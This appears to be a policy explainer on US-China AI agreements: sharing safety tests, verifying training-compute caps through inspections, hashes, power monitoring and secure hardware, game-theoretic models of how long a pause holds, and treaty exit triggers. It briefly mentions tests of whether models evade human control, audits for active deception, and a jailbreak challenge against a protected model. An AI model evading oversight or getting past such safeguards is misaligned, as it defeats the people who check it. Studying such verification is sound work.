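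They consider shared infrastructure and evaluations (tests of AI systems) more difficult. A country could use a shared computing cluster for dangerous projects as well as for safety research. Testing can reveal how to make models more capable, because testers often look for ways to get the best possible performance from a model. For example, telling earlier language models to think step by step greatly improved their results on many tasks. A rival that learned a new technique like this could use it to improve its own models. A good test of a dangerous ability could also help a developer measure its progress towards building that ability. Tests for false or biased content carry much less risk, as does general software for running tests.

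These judgements are based on reasoning, not on measurements of what past cooperation has leaked, but rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more willing to share tests, including tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Sheehan accepts that learning to test for an ability is sometimes close to learning to build it, but argues that a country would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, though nobody can measure safety that precisely, and a small gain in capability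 could matter a lot if it helped with biological weapons. If the details are too risky to share, Sheehan would have the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also favours a modest exchange of technical practices, and would keep export controls and access to American models out of the talks. Bessent's plan for the two countries to share testing methods fits this approach, but its risk depends on which methods they share. They could safely compare how they record results or how they decide that a safeguard has failed. The exact instructions and tools that make a model best at breaking into a network would be much harder to share safely, because they could also help a government carry out an attack.

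## How could limits on AI be checked?

Inspectors can check whether a company trained a model with more than a set amount of compute, or whether the chips in a building are being used as their owner says, but they cannot check whether a country is "developing AI responsibly". Negotiators therefore have to turn a broad aim into claims that evidence could prove false.

### From an aim to a claim

If two governments wanted to stop anyone from building much more powerful AI while leaving existing services running, they would need to distinguish training a model from inference. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests.

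| Aim | Claim | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains a much more powerful model | No training run uses more than a set amount of compute | How much work the chips did, and what it was for |
| Existing services continue | These chips only serve customers | That the chips did inference and no training |
| Only tested models help with AI research | The model running here is the one that passed the tests | That the two models are identical |
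| Training follows an approved plan | The developer used the agreed code and data | That repeating part of the training gives the same result |

One of the most detailed plans for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Further training of existing models could use up to $10^{23}$ operations. The cap is strict enough that it would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$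 operations to train.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Other proposals set the cap much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four, with bans that start at between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ operations. A lower cap leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it requires inspectors to find much smaller groups of chips.

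*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) discusses three complementary ways to check claims like these. Broadly, oversight relies on people who visit sites and read documents, proof relies on calculations that an outsider can test, and infrastructure builds the check into the chips and data centres.

To see how these methods might work together, suppose an American company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and says the chips are used only to serve customers. Chinese inspectors want to know whether this is true.

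### Oversight: counting the chips

The plan from Scher and colleagues would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. At the American data centre, the check might go like this:

1. The company registers the site's location, the number and type of its chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected.
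2. Inspectors compare the serial numbers with records from chip factories and sellers.
3. They visit the building and count the chips. They also look at the power supply, because 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and a much larger supply would need explaining.
4. The company updates its entry every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before it moves any chips, so that inspectors can watch.

These steps can confirm that the declared chips exist and are where the company says they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility study from April 2026, rates physical inspection as ready to use now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. The number of large sites looks manageable. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide.

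Governments could practise verification before they agree on any limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes site visits as an established way to enforce export controls, and video inspections as a relatively established one. It suggests that experience with smuggled chips could later help governments monitor an international agreement.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Auditors can read internal documents and question staff, but how much they learn depends on their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. It recommends the first as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.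 The highest level, which includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible. A rival government would worry most about active deception, so the audits companies could have soon would probably not satisfy it.

### Proof: checking the records

To learn what the chips have been doing, inspectors can repeat some of the recorded work and see whether they get the same answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version of this for customers who pay another company to train or run a model:

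1. The operator divides the work into blocks and saves the state of the calculation at the start and end of each one.
2. It makes a hash of the saved data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal what the data are.
3. The customer repeats chosen blocks inside a sealed part of a processor, which protects the operator's model.
4. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the records. If the results also match, allowing for small rounding differences, the operator did the calculation it described.

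Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the blocks instead of all of them. If 4% of the blocks were false, repeating 75 would catch at least one false block about 95% of the time.

This method's main weakness is that it tests only the work the operator recorded. A company could keep accurate records of its customer service and also train a model without recording it. Inspectors therefore need some evidence that does not come from the company.

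Some of that evidence could come from the data centre's connections to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that intercepts all traffic on these connections and keeps only hashes of it. Inspectors could later ask the company for a customer's request, check it against the hash, and run the model again to see whether it gives the recorded reply. The device does not observe traffic between the chips, which would be more direct evidence of what they were computing.

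A data centre's power use offers another clue to whether it is training AI. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as a power draw that rises and falls about once a second, and inference as a draw without that rhythm. But the equipment that delivers the power can mask the signal, so its absence does not prove that no training is happening.

Engineers began building some of these tools in 2026. Amodo is working on a pilot system that repeats calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and uses devices to monitor the network. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Both descriptions come from the builders, and Amodo's single rack has far fewer than 10,000 chips.

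Cryptography might eventually let inspectors see even less. An article in Lawfare explains that a company could run an agreed test on its private data and prove that the result was genuine without showing anyone the data. The idea has drawn interest in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that developers should not be the only ones who hold the records of what their models did. Some recent Nvidia chips can already support such proofs on a limited scale, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, but data centres would need much better security for the most sensitive work.

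### Reaching a judgement

After 30 days, the inspectors at the American data centre have to account for 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 720 hours). If the chips run as fast as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run at the $10^{24}$ cap takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or less than 4% of the total. Records that covered 95% of the chip-hours would leave 360,000 unaccounted for, which is enough for a banned run.

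Suppose the company reports that its chips spent 6.5 million chip-hours serving customers, 500,000 idle and 200,000 on maintenance tests. The inspectors rerun a random sample of the customer requests and compare the idle periods with the power readings. They also check how the chips are connected, because with current methods training needs much faster connections than inference. If everything matches and the company can document the maintenance, the inspectors can reasonably conclude that its claim is true.

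If the company cannot document the maintenance, the case is harder to judge. The unexplained 200,000 hours are too few for a run at the cap but enough for about 70 runs at the $10^{22}$ level, where the plan starts to require approval. The hours might also result from careless record-keeping. The plan from Scher and colleagues requires chips to be switched off when inspectors cannot get enough assurance about their use. That is a strong safeguard in principle, but the two governments would still have to agree on how much assurance is enough.

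The company's claim could also be true without making anyone much safer, because a customer might use the model to design a better one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues' view in 2025, that existing models did not seem capable enough for this to matter much, already looks out of date. The company would therefore have to claim that its chips serve customers who are not doing banned research. To check that, a person or an automated system would have to examine the content of the requests, which is among the information that companies and governments most want to protect.

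### Infrastructure: chips that report on themselves

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could give reliable evidence about their own use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, consider a technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would have a small security processor beside it in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could keep track of the chip's work and make claims about it that outsiders could verify. It would work roughly as follows:

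1. The countries agree on a design. If neither trusts the other's engineers, each could supply one of two security processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.
2. Inspectors monitor the factories and test a random sample of the finished devices. If they test one in 1,000 and someone has slipped in 1,000 faulty devices, they have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them.
3. A data centre installs the devices. Each security processor signs statements about its chip's work, for example that the chip did no training that month.
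4. Inspectors check the signatures and visit now and then to look for signs of tampering.

If the hardware is secure, this could establish much more than a visit would, and inspectors would not need to see any customer data. But everyone has to trust the device, and a single flaw in its software could let someone tamper with a huge number of chips at once. Existing chips also lack the extra processor.

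The technology is also not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a version able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years, although weaker versions might take only months. The estimate was more than a year old when they cited it, and they knew of no significant progress since. They think engineers could add such devices to existing chips within one or two years if someone was already tracking those chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that governments could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

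### Should the hardware detect breaches or prevent them?

Besides reporting, the security processor could block a chip from taking part in a training run above the cap unless the model had passed certain safety checks. Aarne and Petrie call an agreement ruleset-based if the hardware enforces it in this way, and verification-based if the hardware only reports.

A ruleset would need updating as AI changed. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie describe, every major party has to sign each update, so none can rewrite the rules alone. Each update expires after a period such as three months, so no one can keep using an old one. But if the parties failed to agree on the next update, chips everywhere could lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of parties extend the existing rules.

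Prevention is safer than detection in one respect, because a government could not suddenly leave the agreement and use all its chips for a banned project. But Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on detection would probably be more stable, and they use a simple model to explain why.

In the model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two countries. If one breaks it, both start to race. Winning is worth $W$, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If $d$ is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and $p$ is the chance that the country that cheated first wins otherwise, neither country gains by cheating as long as

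$$W(1-d)\,p < 1$$

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Cheating then pays only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that figure falls to 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. With $W$ at 1.5, a chance of catastrophe above one third would make cheating a bad bet even for a country that was certain to beat its rival. (Aarne and Petrie give a higher threshold, $1/W$, but the formula implies $1 - 1/W$.)

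The type of agreement affects $p$, the cheater's chance of winning. If the hardware only reports, a country that detects a breach can respond at once with all its own chips, which keeps $p$ fairly close to 50%. If the hardware enforces the rules, a country that secretly found a way around them could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked.

The argument is convincing as long as the breach is detected quickly. It is weaker if a few hours of cheating could give a country a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie accept that prevention might be better in that case, but in 2025 they did not find that scenario very plausible. Neither kind of hardware would reveal a project run on chips without the security processor.

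### Why research is harder to check than training

Even under a cap on training, researchers could find ways to get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or allow it to be trained with much less compute. The ban would also cover better AI chips and methods for training a model across many scattered sites, because both would make the agreement harder to verify. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

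Large training runs need thousands of chips, but research often does not. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had been developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The proposed agreement would let anyone own twice that many without telling inspectors. Some ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier would eventually need more chips, but they could make a good deal of progress first.

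Banned research is also hard to define. An inspector can check a training run against a numerical limit, but whether an experiment "materially" advances AI is a matter of opinion. A method developed for medical research might also improve AI in general.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Several could start soon, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors could also work full-time inside AI companies, much as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Having an AI review a company's code might expose fewer secrets, but outsiders would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that the AI was reliable.

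The most useful check may be on the results of research. Under the proposed agreement, training runs above $10^{22}$ operations could use only methods on an approved list. A group that discovered a better method in secret could not use it in a large declared data centre without showing it to inspectors. This would make secret discoveries harder to exploit, though it would not prevent them.

Limits on AI research are easier to check because few people can do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Scher guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The small number of experts also helps only while the research requires them. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, and inspectors may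 have no researchers to interview. Many of these measures also carry a political risk, because a government could use them to monitor or silence scientists.

### What no method covers well

**Undeclared chips** are the biggest gap. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could probably control the chips they know about, and could track new ones because so few factories can make them. Finding chips that someone already owns and has not declared is harder. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15%. A more thorough search would probably find ordinary owners for many of the remaining chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million could still be unaccounted for.

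Large data centres are visible from space, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings. This table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment with the time each site would need to reach the $10^{24}$ cap, using the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume:

| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the cap | Chance of finding it from outside, if nobody is hiding it |
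|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very good |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Poor |
| 100 | 4 months | Very poor |

An undeclared site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the proposed limit in less than two weeks, and satellites would probably miss it. A cap of $10^{27}$ would be much easier to police, because the same site would need more than 30 years to reach it. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide even a site with 100,000 chips, though this would be difficult.

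Inspectors who suspected an undeclared site could ask to visit it. The plan from Scher and colleagues would give them access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But a council that initially included only the United States and China would have to approve each visit by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a member refuse such an inspection, although no member has ever asked for one.

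**Small or distributed training** could be hard to detect. If developers learn to train strong models with little compute, or across many small sites, each site could look harmless by itself. Governments could lower the limits in response, but they would then have to monitor many more people and buildings. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a strong model, and inspectors may not learn of them until someone uses them in a declared data centre.

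**Stealing a model** lets a thief avoid a training limit, because the thief doesn't need to train anything. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might have to break into only one secure device to get a copy. Scher doubts that AI companies could keep their models safe from a well-resourced government. Anyone can download many powerful models, including many of the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations by mid-2025. An agreement could restrict further training of those models, but it could not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

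## How long could an agreement hold as AI advances?

Suppose the United States and China ban every training run above $10^{24}$ operations, and inspectors can enforce the ban when it takes effect. Even if both governments complied for five years, the ban might no longer restrain much by the end of that period.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a run at the cap produces a stronger model each year. If the compute needed falls tenfold every two years, the pace that Ho and colleagues cite, then less than five and a half years after signing, a run of $10^{24}$ operations would match what a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ achieved at signing. Training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known when Epoch AI compiled its figures, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

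Progress might be slower under a cap that confines developers to small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training methods that help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Developers under a cap would gain less from such methods and would struggle to learn which ones work at scale. But AI now speeds up the research itself. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluation organisation METR found capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably explains most of the acceleration.

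Because the cap counts operations, more and better chips don't change what it allows, but they do let more people break it, and do so faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. According to Epoch AI, the record for the most powerful single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

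Permitted models also get cheaper to use. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. This is the cost of running models, not training them, so it does not show how fast a training cap erodes. But lower running costs let a company run more copies of a permitted model, and a model that is harmless at a hundred copies might not be at a million.

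Safeguards written for one year's models may not suit the next year's. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that in METR's latest measurements, on mostly software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The compute used in the largest training runs was also rising quickly over this period, so a cap on training compute would presumably slow the growth in time horizons.

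### A shrinking response window

Growing compute would weaken even an agreement that froze AI completely. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, explains why in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries that stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. In the model, the follower is six months behind the leader. If it secretly kept making its AI more capable, it would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these to learn from as the gap closes.

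Those 12 months, minus any time the leader needs to restart its own work, are the leader's response window, the time it has to detect and answer a secret advance before the advance becomes decisive.

During the pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. A secret project that starts later therefore takes less time to catch up. After one year of perfect compliance the window is 8.6 months, and after two years it is 5.7 months. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

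Whether the countries keep the agreement depends on six quantities:

- $C$ is a country's payoff if both pause.
- $T$ is its payoff if it advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time.
- $R$ is its payoff if both race.
- $w$ is the response window, in months.
- $m$ is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that it would reveal a secret advance.
- $\eta$ is what each country pays per unit of $m$.

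$T$ is larger than $C$, and $C$ is larger than $R$, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If a country cheats, the chance that its rival finds out in time is $1-e^{-mw}$. The rival then restarts, and the cheater gets $R$ instead of $T$. Cheating is no better than complying as long as

$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}$$

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, so $m$ can be at most $(C-R)/\eta$. An agreement is therefore possible only if

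$$\frac{\ln[(T-R)/(C-R)]}{w} \le \frac{C-R}{\eta}$$

In Gan's main example, $C$ is 2.5, $T$ is 3.2, $R$ is 1.0 and $\eta$ is 27. The logarithm is 0.383 and the right-hand side is 0.0556, so the window $w$ must be at least 6.89 months. It falls below that after month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed ($m$) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
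|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement was worth.

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. After that, the model no longer applies because Gan's 36-month pause is due to end before a cheater could catch up, so this date does not mark the agreement's failure. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, which they never have, so no agreement is possible. Slow reactions also bring the last workable date forward, from month 18.9 to 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart its programme, and to 10.9 if it needs two.

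In this example, monitoring at the minimum level that deters cheating catches only about 32% of secret advances in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Even if the countries spent all their gains from cooperation on monitoring, they would catch only 49% at the start of the pause. A government that thought it would lose its independence if another country cheated successfully would probably want a much higher detection rate.

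### Closer rivals and shared safety research

The window is shorter when the follower depends less on the leader's ideas, because the follower's own research does not slow as the gap closes. A follower that starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries in the example would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

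If the two countries are equally advanced, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead equals 12 months of full-speed progress, but it cannot begin if six months of progress is enough.

The United States and China fall between these cases. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months, close to the lag in Gan's example. But Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. China has roughly 14% as much AI compute as the United States, based on the national shares reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If both countries used the same fraction of their chips for AI research,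 Gan's intermediate cases suggest that the agreement would last 2.5 to 8 months. This is a rough inference, since nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their chips between research and serving customers.

Countries could make the agreement last longer by requiring each other to do the same amount of safety research and checking that they do it. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying the same reduction to the main example raises $C$ from 2.5 to 2.6, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Cheating becomes less attractive because only countries that keep the agreement get the extra safety. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

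### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring rather than estimating them from evidence. Gan assumes that strategic control is worth four times as much as survival without it, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

Other assumptions give very different dates. Gan's simulation of AI development puts the risk at 2.3% for a full 36-month pause and 80% for an immediate race. With those figures in the game, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4. If the risk from a race is only 28%, the countries gain less from pausing, and the agreement fails almost immediately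 at the original monitoring cost.

The result also rests on these assumptions:

- Overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats for the whole 36 months overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches expert-level AI first after it restarts. If only the final goal mattered, this cheating would not be decisive.
- Monitoring never produces a false alarm, and inspections reveal nothing that threatens a country's security. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that the second part is unrealistic.
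- The leader's own chance to cheat does not improve as compute grows. If it does, and a lead of 12 months is decisive, the last date falls to month 12.4.
- The countries decide once about each stage of the pause. If they expected to renew the agreement many times, cooperation might be easier.

In the model, an agreement could work when all these conditions hold, but mutual racing is still a stable outcome, so countries might race instead.

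As long as compute grows while the frontier stands still, a project that breaks the pause later will go faster. That effect is more dependable than the dates, which depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last date in the main example would fall to month 10.9. Li's figure for growth is 2.6 times a year, which is slower than Gan's assumption of four. For two equal countries that need a 12-month lead, using Li's figure in Gan's formula moves the last date from month 12.4 to about month 17. Limiting the supply of new chips would therefore make a pause last longer, even if every chip already in use stayed where it was.

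### Plan A and its five-year pause

Some proposals need an agreement to last much longer than this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends one such proposal, Plan A, in its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. Under Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, gradually raise a shared ceiling on how capable AI may be, and pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts. They restart in 2040, after using that AI to work out how to keep superintelligence under control.

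In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to the scenario explains why the deal should not last for many decades. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware. A long delay would also postpone AI's help with other dangers, such as pandemics. But the planners do not treat 2040 as a deadline. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he was not sure even a decade would be enough. Their summary of the interview adds that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had found a solution.

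A five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Gan also modeled a planned six-year pause with slower AI progress, and cooperation still became impossible after month 19.1. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research methods could also be a problem, because it would help other countries catch up, and in Gan's model countries have less time to respond when the gap between them is smaller.

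A cheater under Plan A, however, should have much less to work with than Gan's follower, which secretly continues its whole research programme. Plan A expects inspectors to find 98.5% of all chips, and calculates that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, the pause could well last five years, but it depends on inspectors finding nearly every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of 20.2 million chips could remain unaccounted for, or about 5%, which is more than three times the share Plan A expects to stay hidden.

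The growth of compute would also make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, it would increase almost 120-fold during the five-year pause, and a new race would start with all of it. Kokotajlo therefore wants the countries to destroy data centres built since the deal if the deal breaks down. This would restore much of the lost response time, but governments would have to do it just when they had stopped trusting each other, and neither would want to go first. The promise would be more believable if each country could disable the other's new data centres itself.

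### When should a limit end?

A limit that stays in place after the danger has passed would deprive people of useful technology, so negotiators also need to decide what would justify relaxing it. Finke looked for precedents in eight treaties or groups of treaties. Four concern nuclear weapons or defences against them: START and its successors, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The others are the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ozone treaties and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of the eight sets a goal that would end the whole treaty once met. Their provisions for ending obligations mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

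Several of these treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but this has not prevented disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 so that it could build defences the treaty banned.

Finke judges possible triggers for relaxing a limit on training compute by four criteria. Finke gives the most weight to accuracy, which means that the trigger tracks whether AI has really become safer, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. Next is sovereignty, which means that states keep enough control over their own affairs. The last two are verifiability, which means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, and precedent, which means that similar conditions have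 worked before.

| Trigger | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A shared global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

These grades are Finke's own judgements. The "medium" grade for the accuracy of an incident-free record seems generous, since Finke concedes that a lack of accidents with restricted AI is weak evidence of what would happen without the restrictions.

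**A fixed date** is simple, but it has no connection to whether AI is safe. Companies could spend the last year stockpiling chips and lobbying against renewal. One advantage, which follows from Gan's model, is that a cheater has much less to gain if the pause is due to end before they could catch up, so several short terms may be more stable than one long one.

**Expert judgement** could follow the evidence more closely. Governments might ask a council of experts whether the limit would make catastrophe over the next 25 years substantially less likely. But the experts may be more or less cautious than the governments, or worry about different things, such as rogue AI instead of unemployment. Governments that expect to be overruled may refuse to join. Finke suggests giving the council narrower questions instead, such as whether developers can now prove that a certain kind of system will meet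 its safety requirements.

**Tests of AI systems** produce results that depend heavily on how hard the testers try, even though testing seems more objective. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions, and nobody got it to answer all ten. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty would have to specify who tests, for how long and for what rewards.

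Tests of how capable a model is, which a treaty could use to tighten a limit as well as to relax it, raise similar problems. METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The benchmark may also exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with task lengths recorded inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. If a treaty set its limit at a 30-hour task, there would be plenty of room to dispute whether a model had reached it. Time horizons would work better as a warning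 that a limit needs review than as the limit itself.

Finke recommends combining an expiry date with expert advice. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. This resembles the ozone treaties, in which states first agreed to study the problem and settled the details later, except that the restrictions on AI would start immediately.

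The recommendation protects sovereignty well, but it gives a lot of power to the party that worries least about AI. That party could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limit to expire. Finke suggests one possible remedy, letting a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions without everyone else.

Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months could be too long if construction gets faster. It could also be too short for the remaining members if the departing state prepared before giving notice. Finke would omit the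 withdrawal clause if no outsider could reach the frontier.

### Changing a limit without a new treaty

Negotiators can avoid reopening the whole treaty by putting the purpose and procedures in the main text and the numbers in an annex that is easier to change. The Montreal Protocol works this way. A two-thirds vote of its members, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds all members about six months later, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker procedure for technical changes to its annexes. A change recommended by its executive council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days.

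An AI agreement could give a technical body similar powers over a compute cap. For example:

1. The main text bans the training of models substantially more capable than those at signing, and the annex sets the cap at $10^{24}$ operations.
2. Every three months, the technical body estimates how much ability developers can now get from a run at the cap.
3. It can lower the cap by up to 30% at a time. The new figure takes effect after 30 days unless a large majority of members objects.
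4. Raising the cap requires the consent of both the United States and China.

Under these rules, no single country could block a tighter limit, but either of the two leading countries could block a looser one. States would accept the arrangement more readily because the main text restricts how far and how fast the body can act.

This would keep the cap up to date only for a while. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold every two years, the technical body would have to cut the cap by about 25% every quarter to keep the same models out of reach. After four years, the cap would be $10^{22}$ operations. Under the plan from Scher and colleagues, anyone could own 16 H100 chips without declaring them, and those chips could perform that many operations in about a week. The body would then have to permit more capable models or ask governments to inspect universities and small businesses.

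## Who has to take part, and what would keep them in?

The number of states an agreement needs depends on what it requires and on how easily an outsider could undo it. Two governments can warn each other about AI incidents without anyone else's help, but they cannot keep a dangerous model off the internet if a developer in a third country publishes it.

### How many states each level needs

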